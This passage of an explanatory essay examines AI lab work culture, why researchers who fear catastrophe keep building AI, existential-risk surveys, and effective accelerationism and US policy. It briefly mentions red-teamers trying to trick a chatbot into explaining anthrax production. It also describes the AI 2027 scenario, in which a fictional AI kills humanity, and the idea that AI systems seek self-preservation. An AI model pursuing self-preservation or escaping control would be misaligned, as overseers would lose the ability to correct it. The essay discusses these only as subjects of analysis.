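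OpenAI's 2022 holiday party closely fits Durkheim's model. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" Employees also made a "Feel the AGI" emoji for their internal messages, which let them keep using the symbol at work. In Durkheim's terms, the staff could have mistaken the energy of the party for evidence about the technology.

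But the chant may have been partly a joke, and the model would apply equally well to a football match. The article does not show that the people who chanted worked longer or judged AI less carefully afterwards. Rituals can also encourage caution. At a retreat described in the same article, Sutskever burned a wooden figure representing an AI that did not share human aims, to symbolise OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles.

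A stronger case is the **hackathon**, an event at which teams quickly build a piece of software, often over a weekend, and then demonstrate it. For *Hackathons as Co-optation Ritual* (2017), the sociologists Sharon Zukin and Max Papadantonakis observed seven hackathons in New York and interviewed people there. They found the ingredients of an interaction ritual and an emotional high. Participants gained skills and contacts, but the sociologists concluded that the corporate sponsors stood to gain more. Participants also learned to see intense unpaid work as an extraordinary opportunity. This seems a fair account of what each side gained, though it may underrate how much people enjoy building things with friends for two days.

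Every's *Here's What I Saw at an AI Hackathon* describes a trip to San Francisco for an event called AI Hack Week. The writer went to find out how it felt to enter the "knee of the curve", futurist Ray Kurzweil's phrase for the point at which exponential growth suddenly becomes dramatic. An exponential curve has no such point, and where it seems to bend depends on the chart's scale. One of the projects impressed the writer as much as any weekend demonstration he had seen.

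He came expecting to witness history, and a hackathon can easily confirm that expectation because teams choose what to show, the audience wants them to succeed, and nobody has to maintain the software the following year. He may still have been right to be impressed.

### Stress at the UK AI Security Institute

Some of the clearest reports of harm come from people who don't build AI products. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, sometimes before their release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax.

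In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that stress had forced several AISI employees to take sick leave. According to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Babel, they were receiving psychological help, and four people blamed tight schedules for testing models. A former employee said specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially worried by the latest jump in AI's abilities. A summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, includes a former employee's warning that believing you work on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture.

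"Several" is a vague number, and the report relies mostly on unnamed people. Mental ill health is a common reason for long absences across the British civil service, so the cases don't prove that AISI is unusually hard on its staff. AISI offers recruits at least 25 days of annual leave and freedom to do research "without product pressure". But it also promises support so they can "ship quickly", and describes itself as "a startup in government" with "an urgent mission".

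The institute is a useful comparison because it has no shares to offer and no product to sell, so neither can explain the strain there. It does, however, have to work to the labs' release dates. If a company plans to launch a model in two weeks, outside testers have at most two weeks to examine it. Rivalry between companies can therefore exhaust testers who aren't competing themselves. When experienced testers fall ill, the remaining staff have even less time to find dangerous behaviour.

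The hurry also burdens other people. French-Owen thanked Leah, who did most of the childcare during his late nights. Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, told the BBC that Google had moved processors and memory to AI projects, and that other engineering systems then failed more often. Engineers had to work through the night to deal with the problems. He said his sleep and health improved after he left.

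### Hype, incentives or conviction?

Long hours are poor evidence of hype, because people can work very hard without believing that AGI is near. Data General's engineers worked long hours to build a minicomputer, and ordinary start-up incentives could explain most of what the founders in San Francisco told Mission Local. Tong Yu, who founded an AI companionship app, called the boom "a new way of getting rich". Bahá thought that even if it fizzled, he and his colleagues could create another company.

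Conviction better explains why rich researchers who could stop working don't. It probably contributes to the stress at AISI too, although deadlines alone could cause much of that. But conviction can't explain why the former OpenAI employee's hours fell after a move to another AI company, since people rarely stop believing in AI because they change employers. This is only one person, who may have changed jobs to get shorter hours. Still, the case suggests that how late people work depends more on deadlines and managers than on beliefs, which matter more for who joins a lab and stays.

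None of this shows how common such long weeks are. Journalists looking for overwork will find overworked people, while employees with calm jobs have little reason to contact them. Axios concluded that 100-hour weeks seemed limited to a small group of highly paid experts. The labs could compare their building-access records with their launch dates to see whether 90-hour weeks are occasional sprints by a few teams or a normal part of working there.

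## Why do people who expect serious harm from AI keep building it?

Some people who work at AI companies think AI could kill everyone. In May 2023, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The signers included top executives of three leading AI companies, which went on training more powerful models. People inside the labs give their own reasons for continuing, though from outside it can look like either dishonesty or recklessness.

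### What researchers told Jasmine Sun

Sun interviewed researchers at frontier labs off the record, some of them friends and some strangers, for about an hour each. She asked what they expected AI to do to the world, and what advice they would give a normal 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and rarely thinks about AI. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, had no idea what to advise, she told 80,000 Hours. They expected few jobs to be left for someone like that. It was also not uncommon for lab researchers to put the chance of AI killing everybody at around 10%. Sun said she probably wouldn't build such a technology herself, so she asked them why they did.

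Hope may be the most common reason. If AI goes well, it could cure diseases, make goods very cheap and free people from demeaning work, and many researchers consider that worth a painful transition. The same person can be both hopeful and afraid. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

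Sun found another common answer more disturbing. Many researchers believe somebody will build AGI whether or not they help. If Anthropic dropped out, for instance, OpenAI, Google and xAI would carry on. So it seems better to them to work inside a lab, where they can make the product safer and also earn a stake in the future.

A few influential people told Sun they didn't much mind whether humans stayed in control. One man at a conference workshop worried that humans, whom he called "the monkeys", would still be in charge after AGI. Sun thinks such views are rare inside the labs, and her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, wondered whether some of this talk was just posturing.

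These interviews show what reasons exist but not how common each one is. Sun chose people partly through her own social circle, and researchers who dislike talking to journalists could decline. The questions may also have affected the answers, because people who have just said that their work might kill everyone will probably look for a justification when asked why they do it. At Los Alamos, the reason Joseph Rotblat heard most often was curiosity, which is missing from Sun's main list but may be just as common at AI labs.

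### Joining a lab to escape the underclass

Fear of a permanent underclass gives people a reason to build AI even if they don't believe that doing so will make it safer. In her New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, Sun (2026) reports that most economists and AI experts don't expect the most extreme version of this scenario. She interviewed more than 50 technical researchers, economists and policy specialists for the essay, according to jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*.

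A young engineer may join an AI company as protection against AI making labour worthless, even without thinking that outcome likely. Shares in the company would pay off if it happened, and the salary is excellent if it doesn't. But each engineer who joins for this reason also helps to automate other people's jobs, and if enough engineers do this, they bring that outcome closer.

Sun thinks this fear helps explain why so many talented people join a few labs, because she has heard it in many private conversations. But its influence is hard to separate from the ordinary appeal of a very well-paid job. In China she met less panic about AI and jobs but a similar sense that AI was unstoppable, and most office workers there were trying to get better at using it than their peers. People who believe AI is inevitable evidently respond to it in different ways.

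### Better us than them

The main moral argument for building dangerous AI goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever we do.
2. How it turns out depends heavily on who builds it first.
3. We are more careful than the people who would otherwise be in front.
4. Therefore, we should be in front.

OpenAI began with an argument that Sam Altman made to Elon Musk in a May 2015 email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. When Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December, they said it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

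In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocating safety and good policy would not be enough. It also worried that AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites that warning in arguing that competing labs should do safety research together. OpenAI also promised in the Charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. Labs rarely say in advance what would make them stop. But OpenAI itself would have to decide whether a rival met these conditions, and a company in a race has little reason to decide that one does.

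Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company finished a first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it for research and began offering Claude to customers only after other companies had come closer to matching it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some safety research requires the most capable models, so a careful organisation must be able to train them. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it called building a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet", on the reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier.

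The bet also depends on how much a careful newcomer makes everyone else hurry. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *k* if a careless developer wins the race and *c* if the newcomer does, and the newcomer has a chance *p* of winning. Let *r* be the risk added by the extra hurry. Entering the race then reduces the risk of catastrophe only if *p*(*k* − *c*) is greater than *r*.

In an invented example, a new AI company has a one-in-three chance of winning the race, and its winning would cut the risk of serious harm from 20% to 10%. That lowers the overall risk by about 3.3 percentage points. If its entry also adds 4 points by making everyone hurry, the overall risk rises. Nobody knows the real numbers. Founders probably think much more about how careful they are than about the risk they add by making everyone hurry, because their own caution is easier for them to see.

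### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

One company is very unlikely to prevent powerful AI by closing down, because its customers would switch to competitors and many of its researchers would probably follow. But even if powerful AI is coming anyway, the company's departure might delay it. If a dangerous model arrived six months later, and people used that time to learn how to control it, the delay could be valuable.

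The argument is also partly circular. If each of five companies says it must continue because the other four will, each is citing a race that it helps sustain. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop on their own, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The same article notes that Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 and that Altman agreed, which suggests that neither considers the current pace inevitable.

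Individuals usually argue that "if I don't do it, someone else will". This is a decent argument for an engineer whom a lab could replace within weeks, although the replacement might do the safety work just as well. It is much weaker for the best researchers. Sun points out that labs offer some of them $100 million packages because so few people have their skills. If they are that hard to replace, their leaving would slow the lab down.

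### Does it matter who gets there first?

If AI can automate AI research, being first could matter a great deal, because the leader might then improve its models too quickly for anyone to catch up. In 12 of the 25 interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which compared labs with universities, people expected labs to withhold models that can automate research, to preserve a competitive advantage. A former lab researcher feared that the first company to automate research would gain permanent control over AI's future. Others expected companies to sell the models, because they need revenue to satisfy investors and pay for the next round of training.

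A careful developer can prevent an accident only if care is enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will kill everyone, according to a summary in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If they are right, it makes no difference which lab builds it first. If controlling AI turns out to be easy, even a careless company will probably manage it. It would still matter who builds it first, because some people would abuse the power, but that is a reason to want a trustworthy leader rather than good safety researchers.

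The "better us than them" argument is most persuasive if controlling AI is hard but possible. Many people at the labs seem to think it is both. They may be right, but that belief also makes their jobs seem most worthwhile.

### Are the careful ones careful enough?

OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each group may have had good reasons to distrust the last one, but their decisions produced a crowded field of companies whose founders all considered themselves the responsible choice.

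Critics argue that every careful company that joins the race intensifies it. OpenAI is the clearest example, since its release of ChatGPT pushed Google into launching its own chatbot. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said that Anthropic understands the stakes but is "locked in a race to get there first". Even a company that cares about safety has to raise money and keep customers, and both are easier with the best model.

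Defenders reply that Google already had strong language models and somebody would have released a good chatbot within a year or two. They also say a careful company can set an example. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI followed with a similar framework in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic probably had some influence, although the British government was also pressing the labs to publish safety policies.

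The reply that a company can set an example is stronger than the reply about Google. An AI company can spread a good safety practice in a way that an outside critic can't, and rivals can copy the practice without copying the company's models. But this only helps if the practice survives competition. Sun has noticed one reason to doubt that it will, which is that an executive who doesn't care much about safety may pretend to because the best researchers care about it.

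The argument also works better for some jobs than for others. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. That is a sensible test, and a person who studies how to detect deception in models can pass it more easily than one who makes the next model cheaper to train, even at the same careful company. Mary Phuong, also at Google DeepMind, told viewers of the same interview series to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

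### How short timelines hurry the worried

In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

If you think AI will be able to do all AI research by 2028, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate looks useless, and so does a five-year PhD. A job at a frontier lab looks much better, because you can work on the dangerous models straight away. Short timelines therefore push people towards the companies that worry them, and make it tempting to skip checks that would slow the work down.

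In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the ethnography mentioned earlier, in the journal First Monday. Their main finding was that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might read on a careers site that AI risk is the most important problem, learn the jargon on a forum, see a forecast that leaves little time, and enter a competition judged by people who share these assumptions. The student can do all this without meeting anyone who thinks the whole idea is wrong.

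This is a plausible account of how urgency spreads, but it doesn't show that the urgency is mistaken. Most young research fields have close networks, their own vocabulary and insiders who judge one another's work. The biologists who called for the 1974 moratorium all belonged to the same small community, and they were right to be cautious. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that AI safety is more inward-looking than, say, early climate science. It also groups people into one community even though they disagree sharply, including about whether to work at labs at all.

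Some evidence suggests that outsiders rarely check the results. A pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* examined ten papers, and none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. Only one person judged the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations openly, so the problem seems to be too little outside testing more than overconfidence.

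### Two timetables

Two widely read texts gave this urgency specific dates. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He measured progress in "orders of magnitude", or factors of ten, and estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, with better algorithms adding about the same again. He compared GPT-2 in 2019 to a preschooler and GPT-4 in 2023 to a smart high-schooler. He argued that another jump of that size would produce something like an AI researcher, and that millions of copies could then improve AI very quickly.

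The growth in computing power was real, but comparing models to students in different school grades was a loose analogy, and the next tenfold increase may not help as much as the last. Aschenbrenner also wrote that only a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco, understood what was coming. Readers who accepted this could feel that they belonged to a small group with very little time. He concluded that the US had to stay ahead of China, applying the "better us than them" argument to countries. He later founded an investment fund with the same name as the essay.

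Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. The scenario describes, often month by month, how a fictional American company automates its programming and then its research while China tries to catch up. In one ending, the company keeps racing and its AI kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and regains control. Field and colleagues list the scenario among those that gained traction with AI researchers, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read it.

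AI 2027 was presented as a forecast and a warning. It was meant to show how dangerous a race could be, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the US to win one. But the format makes one possible future easy to imagine, and the title fixes a year in people's minds even though the authors' median estimates were later. In the better ending, the Americans can slow down because they are ahead. A worried reader could take that as a reason to join the leading lab.

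*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a small experiment to test whether reading such a text changes experts' minds. It randomly assigned AI experts to read an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, one of two other warnings, or an ordinary news story about AI. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. One reader compared counting orders of magnitude to the old idea that computers would match the brain once they had as many transistors as it has neurons.

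Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also couldn't reproduce how these texts normally spread, because reading a short excerpt for a stranger's survey is very different from discussing the whole text with housemates for a month.

### What published researchers think

The largest surveys of risk attitudes come from AI Impacts, which has polled researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those invited by mistake.

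These researchers gave a median probability of 10% that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5% a year earlier, but this doubling may overstate how much researchers' views changed. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% in the 2023 survey (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3%.

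In the 2016 survey, researchers gave even odds that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the latest survey, that date was 2042. When AI Impacts instead asked when machines could automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions sound similar, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents don't have a firm date in mind.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey. AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that it asked about such outcomes in four ways and got similar answers. That is a good defence against the charge of misleading wording, but it doesn't show whether the people who never replied would have answered similarly. Interest in a topic can change an average a great deal. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5% before the event started.

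By contrast, Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and concluded that most were not very concerned about an existential threat. These results may be compatible, since someone who writes "10%" when asked for a number may still spend more time worrying about fraud or surveillance.

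Field tried to explain the disagreement by emailing 1,090 people, and he got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. The answers formed two clusters. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool that humans can switch off, and they tended to want AGI sooner. Others expected it to become an uncontrollable agent with drives of its own. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

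Field also found that 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, and he suggests some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the term. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

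### What lab employees think

These surveys provide little information about the people building frontier models. AI Impacts thinks they are probably under-represented in its sample, because their companies publish less and less at the venues it draws from. Fewer than 20 respondents in Field's study worked in industry, a category that covered any kind of company.

The evidence from the labs comes from small groups. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, only seven of whom worked at a frontier company at the time. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the researchers had found some interviewees by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion". The non-profit Palisade Research filmed 22 current and former lab employees and has published 12 of the interviews, including those with Nanda and Phuong. Irving put the risk of extinction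 at about 50%, and Nanda put it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found participants through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

There is no good estimate of how many people at frontier labs expect serious harm from AI. Some clearly do, including senior researchers who have little to gain from saying so.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A lab employee could give that answer and keep working on frontier AI, because someone can want everyone to slow down without being willing to stop alone.

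## What do accelerationists believe, and how much influence have they had?

Accelerationists oppose slowing down AI development because they think that AI will do enormous good, that every delay harms people, and that too much caution is more dangerous than too little. Some of their arguments are very strange, while others are ordinary free-market economics. Their slogans spread through Silicon Valley in 2023, and by 2025 people who shared many of their views were advising the US president. It is hard to tell how much influence accelerationism itself had, because many companies would have opposed regulation anyway.

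### From Nick Land to Beff Jezos

Accelerationism is older than the AI boom. Its best-known thinker, the English philosopher Nick Land, worked at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. He described capitalism as an autonomous force remaking society. He expected it to lead to machine intelligence that would surpass humanity, and he didn't think anyone should resist. Some left-wing writers later used the same name for the hope that technology could carry society beyond capitalism.

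Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began on Twitter in May 2022, when a user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that reactions were mixed and that several people asked what e/acc was. The name is a play on effective altruism, whose followers often worry about AI. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded the computing hardware company Extropic. By then, the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had added "e/acc" to their social media profiles.

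Tan described the movement as nonpartisan technological optimism and himself as a moderate Democrat. Xenogothic, a writer from the older accelerationist scene, found this very funny in his blog post *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), because he and his friends had dismissed e/acc from the start as "a centrist accelerationism". Tan's description probably fits many people who adopted the label, but it leaves out most of what the founders wrote.

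### The argument from physics

The fullest early statement came in July 2022 from Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, roughly speaking disorder. The physicist Jeremy England calls this "dissipative adaptation".
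2. Living things are good at this, and intelligent ones are better, so the universe favours the growth of life and intelligence.
3. Capitalism moves resources to the organisations that are most useful to civilisation, which makes it a form of intelligence too. (They credit Land with this idea.)
4. People should therefore help the process along and follow the "will of the universe".

The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* places the first two steps at the core of the movement. They go further than the physics does. The relevant result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, compares a process with the same process running backwards:

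P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy produced and *k* is a constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore extremely unlikely to reverse itself, which is why eggs don't unscramble. But the future with the most entropy isn't necessarily the most likely one. That also depends on which changes are possible from the present state and how fast they happen, which is a problem for a movement whose main demand is speed. At room temperature, for example, thermodynamics favours diamond turning into graphite, but the change is too slow to notice.

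Jezos and bayeslord also argue from evolution that society should protect variety and experiment. They draw on the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. But a flu virus can be very fit without being good for anyone else. Selection also works by letting many variants fail. This is tolerable when the variants are companies, because other companies survive, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI experiment that killed everyone.

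Even if the accelerationists' physics were perfect, it wouldn't support their fourth step. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that we can't work out what we ought to do from facts alone. In a comment below the notes, a reader gives the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. Even if all his facts about nitrogen were right, they wouldn't justify refusing to treat her.

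Accelerationists could reply that they value intelligence and consciousness for their own sake, and that physics only helps explain how to get more of both. This position is coherent, but other people may not share the value it rests on. Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and Jezos considers himself a post-humanist. A future in which machines replaced people might therefore count as a success. Jezos and bayeslord see no need to worry that the machines would lack consciousness, because they think unconscious intelligence would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They offer no evidence for this, and bacteria have thrived for billions of years, apparently without consciousness.

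Accelerationists' case against central control is much better and doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Regulators see only a small part of a complicated economy. Information becomes less reliable as it passes up a hierarchy, and a corrupt or mistaken person at the top can do damage everywhere. Free-market economists have long made similar arguments. But unpredictability is a problem for AI developers too, because they can't be sure how a powerful new model will behave.

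### The argument from lost lives

Most people who like e/acc probably didn't come to it through physics. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, made a simpler, humanitarian case. He argued that AI could prevent deaths from many common causes, including car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He concluded, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in TechRadar), and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

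He also listed his enemies, which he said were bad ideas rather than bad people. 404 Media reported that the ideas included existential risk and "trust and safety", the usual name for the teams that deal with abuse on online platforms. It accused him of attacking a straw man, since most critics of the technology industry don't oppose technology itself.

Andreessen is right that caution can have victims who are hard to see, such as people who die a year before a delayed cure arrives. But Fortune (2023) objected that AI could also end lives. Whether delay would save lives overall depends on how dangerous AI is and how much safer the delay would make it.

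In a 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin said that whether to speed up AI development depends on the chance of a disaster with rogue AI. He thought the benefits would easily justify going faster if the chance were one in 1,000, but that going faster would be crazy if it were one in two. His own estimate was around 10%, which he found almost the most inconvenient number possible.

As a rough calculation, suppose that AI would eventually prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half of all deaths worldwide, and that a one-year delay would postpone this by a year. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If the risk were 0.1%, even eliminating it wouldn't be enough. If it were 1%, the delay would have to remove over a third of the risk, and if it were 10%, about one twenty-fifth.

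These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out future generations, whose inclusion would strengthen the case for delay. It also leaves out how many years each person would have lived, and the chance that a pause makes things worse, for instance by helping a less careful developer. Still, it shows that Andreessen has to assume either that the risk is tiny or that waiting would hardly reduce it. Either could be true, but he would need to argue for it.

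His argument also assumes that the pace of frontier AI determines how soon patients get cures. A new drug still has to go through trials, and doctors could keep using existing medical AI while companies paused training stronger general models. A year's delay at a frontier lab might therefore delay a cure by much less than a year.

### Buterin's "d/acc"

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to Andreessen within weeks with *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to the manifesto. Buterin agreed that technology has made life massively better and that delaying it does great harm. But in his interview with 80,000 Hours, he pictured humanity on a road with a bear behind it and a fork ahead, where only one branch leads somewhere good, so it is dangerous both to stand still and to run without looking.

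Vitalik Buterin called his alternative to effective accelerationism d/acc. The "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised and democratic. He thinks people should speed up technologies that protect better than they attack, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, and prefer ones that don't put a central authority in charge. He argues that if attacking is easy, societies face either constant danger or a protector who takes power and keeps it.

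Both Andreessen and an account devoted to warning about AI shared the essay approvingly, which Wiblin thought might never have happened before. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, created a programme for defensive projects, with a 12-week stipend and an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wrote that the most compelling argument against his first essay came from people who expect AGI soon. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all these defences first, so someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. In response, Buterin described the regulation he would support.

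He would begin with legal liability for people who use AI and the companies that offer or develop it. He also suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that wasn't enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. Nobody could authorise one device without authorising all the others.

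This is a surprising position for Buterin, who started as a techno-optimist, and it shows how much people's positions depend on their views of timelines and risk rather than on whether they like technology. His plan also has problems. It is often unclear which technologies count as defensive, since software that finds security holes, for example, helps attackers as well as defenders. Buterin also thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt them from safety rules.

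### "Doomer" and the appeal of looking reckless

Accelerationists use effective insults for people who want to slow AI development, calling them "decels", short for decelerationists, or "doomers". Both words make caution look like a personal weakness, which lets accelerationists avoid discussing whether a particular danger is real.

Sun told 80,000 Hours about a rise in **vice signalling**, in which founders win attention by advertising that they don't care about the usual objections. Her examples are Mechanize, a start-up that promises to automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan was "Cheat on everything". We can't infer how a company behaves from a slogan like this, which may just be a way to get free publicity from people who share it in outrage.

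Sun thinks this does harm mainly by keeping many impressionable young people from working on safety. A talented student who learns that careful people are embarrassing and that serious people build things may never consider the field.

Sun's claim is plausible, but her evidence so far consists of conversations and impressions. Students who choose to make models more capable may also want the higher salary or find the problems more interesting. To separate these motives, researchers could follow computer science students for several years, ask what they think of "doomers", and record which jobs they apply for. They could also show students the same job advertisement, with the same salary, but describe the job as safety work to only half of them. If the safety version put off mostly students who spend time in accelerationist circles, that would support her claim well.

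Sun mentions some contrary evidence. Technical safety work has money, a professional community and the support of famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton. Many people who make models more capable also care about safety, not least because it is hard to sell a model that doesn't do what customers want. She doubts that Andreessen's teasing stops many people from doing technical work their colleagues respect.

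She is more worried about independent policy work and journalism, which pay less and have less support. Accelerationists aren't the only ones who lower the status of these fields. Sun says journalists often mock people who believe in existential risk, because they think those people have fallen for the companies' marketing. A young reporter who takes AI risk seriously can therefore lose the respect of people who dislike Silicon Valley as well as people who love it.

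The label "doomer" has been especially effective in Washington, according to Sun. She says that Andreessen and David Sacks, an investor who became the White House's adviser on AI, helped persuade many on the American right that AI safety is another name for "woke" regulation. The link isn't obvious, since someone can worry that AI could help build a biological weapon without having any opinion about diversity training or how Facebook moderates posts.

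### Investment and campaign money

There is little sign that accelerationist ideas caused the investment boom. Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI came nine months before Andreessen's manifesto, and Google and Microsoft would have wanted the best chatbot anyway. The ideas may have had more effect on which small companies got money. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), led a $15 million investment in Cluely in 2025, though it may simply have been impressed by how much attention the founders could attract.

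Andreessen had political access before his allies reached the White House. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, listened to him and was about to host him as a star guest at a forum on AI. As a rich and famous investor, Andreessen could probably have got that invitation without writing a manifesto.

In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. The campaign committee can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and its backers included a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Joe Lonsdale. At least one of them was openly sympathetic to accelerationist ideas. On his blog, Lonsdale presents e/acc as an "antidote" to dystopian science fiction and a counterforce to the "doomer" and degrowth movements.

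The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most powerful models to have safety plans and report serious incidents. Some of the advertisements against him were about his former job at Palantir, a data company that Lonsdale co-founded, and the company's work for the immigration authorities. Advertisements like these can frighten other legislators away from AI bills, but they don't show that voters agree with accelerationists. The committee could have made more advertisements about the RAISE Act if it had expected voters to dislike it.

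Supporters of regulation have money too. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

### Policy in Washington and the states

In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. A month later, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, joined the White House as an adviser on AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

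The Trump administration appointed people who were very friendly to accelerationists, but it didn't adopt all of their views. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for deregulation, but also for government tests of frontier models for national security risks and support for research on how AI models work. The plan also treated AI as a race with China. This nationalism fits poorly with e/acc, whose founders wanted intelligence to spread across the universe and had little reason to care which country it came from.

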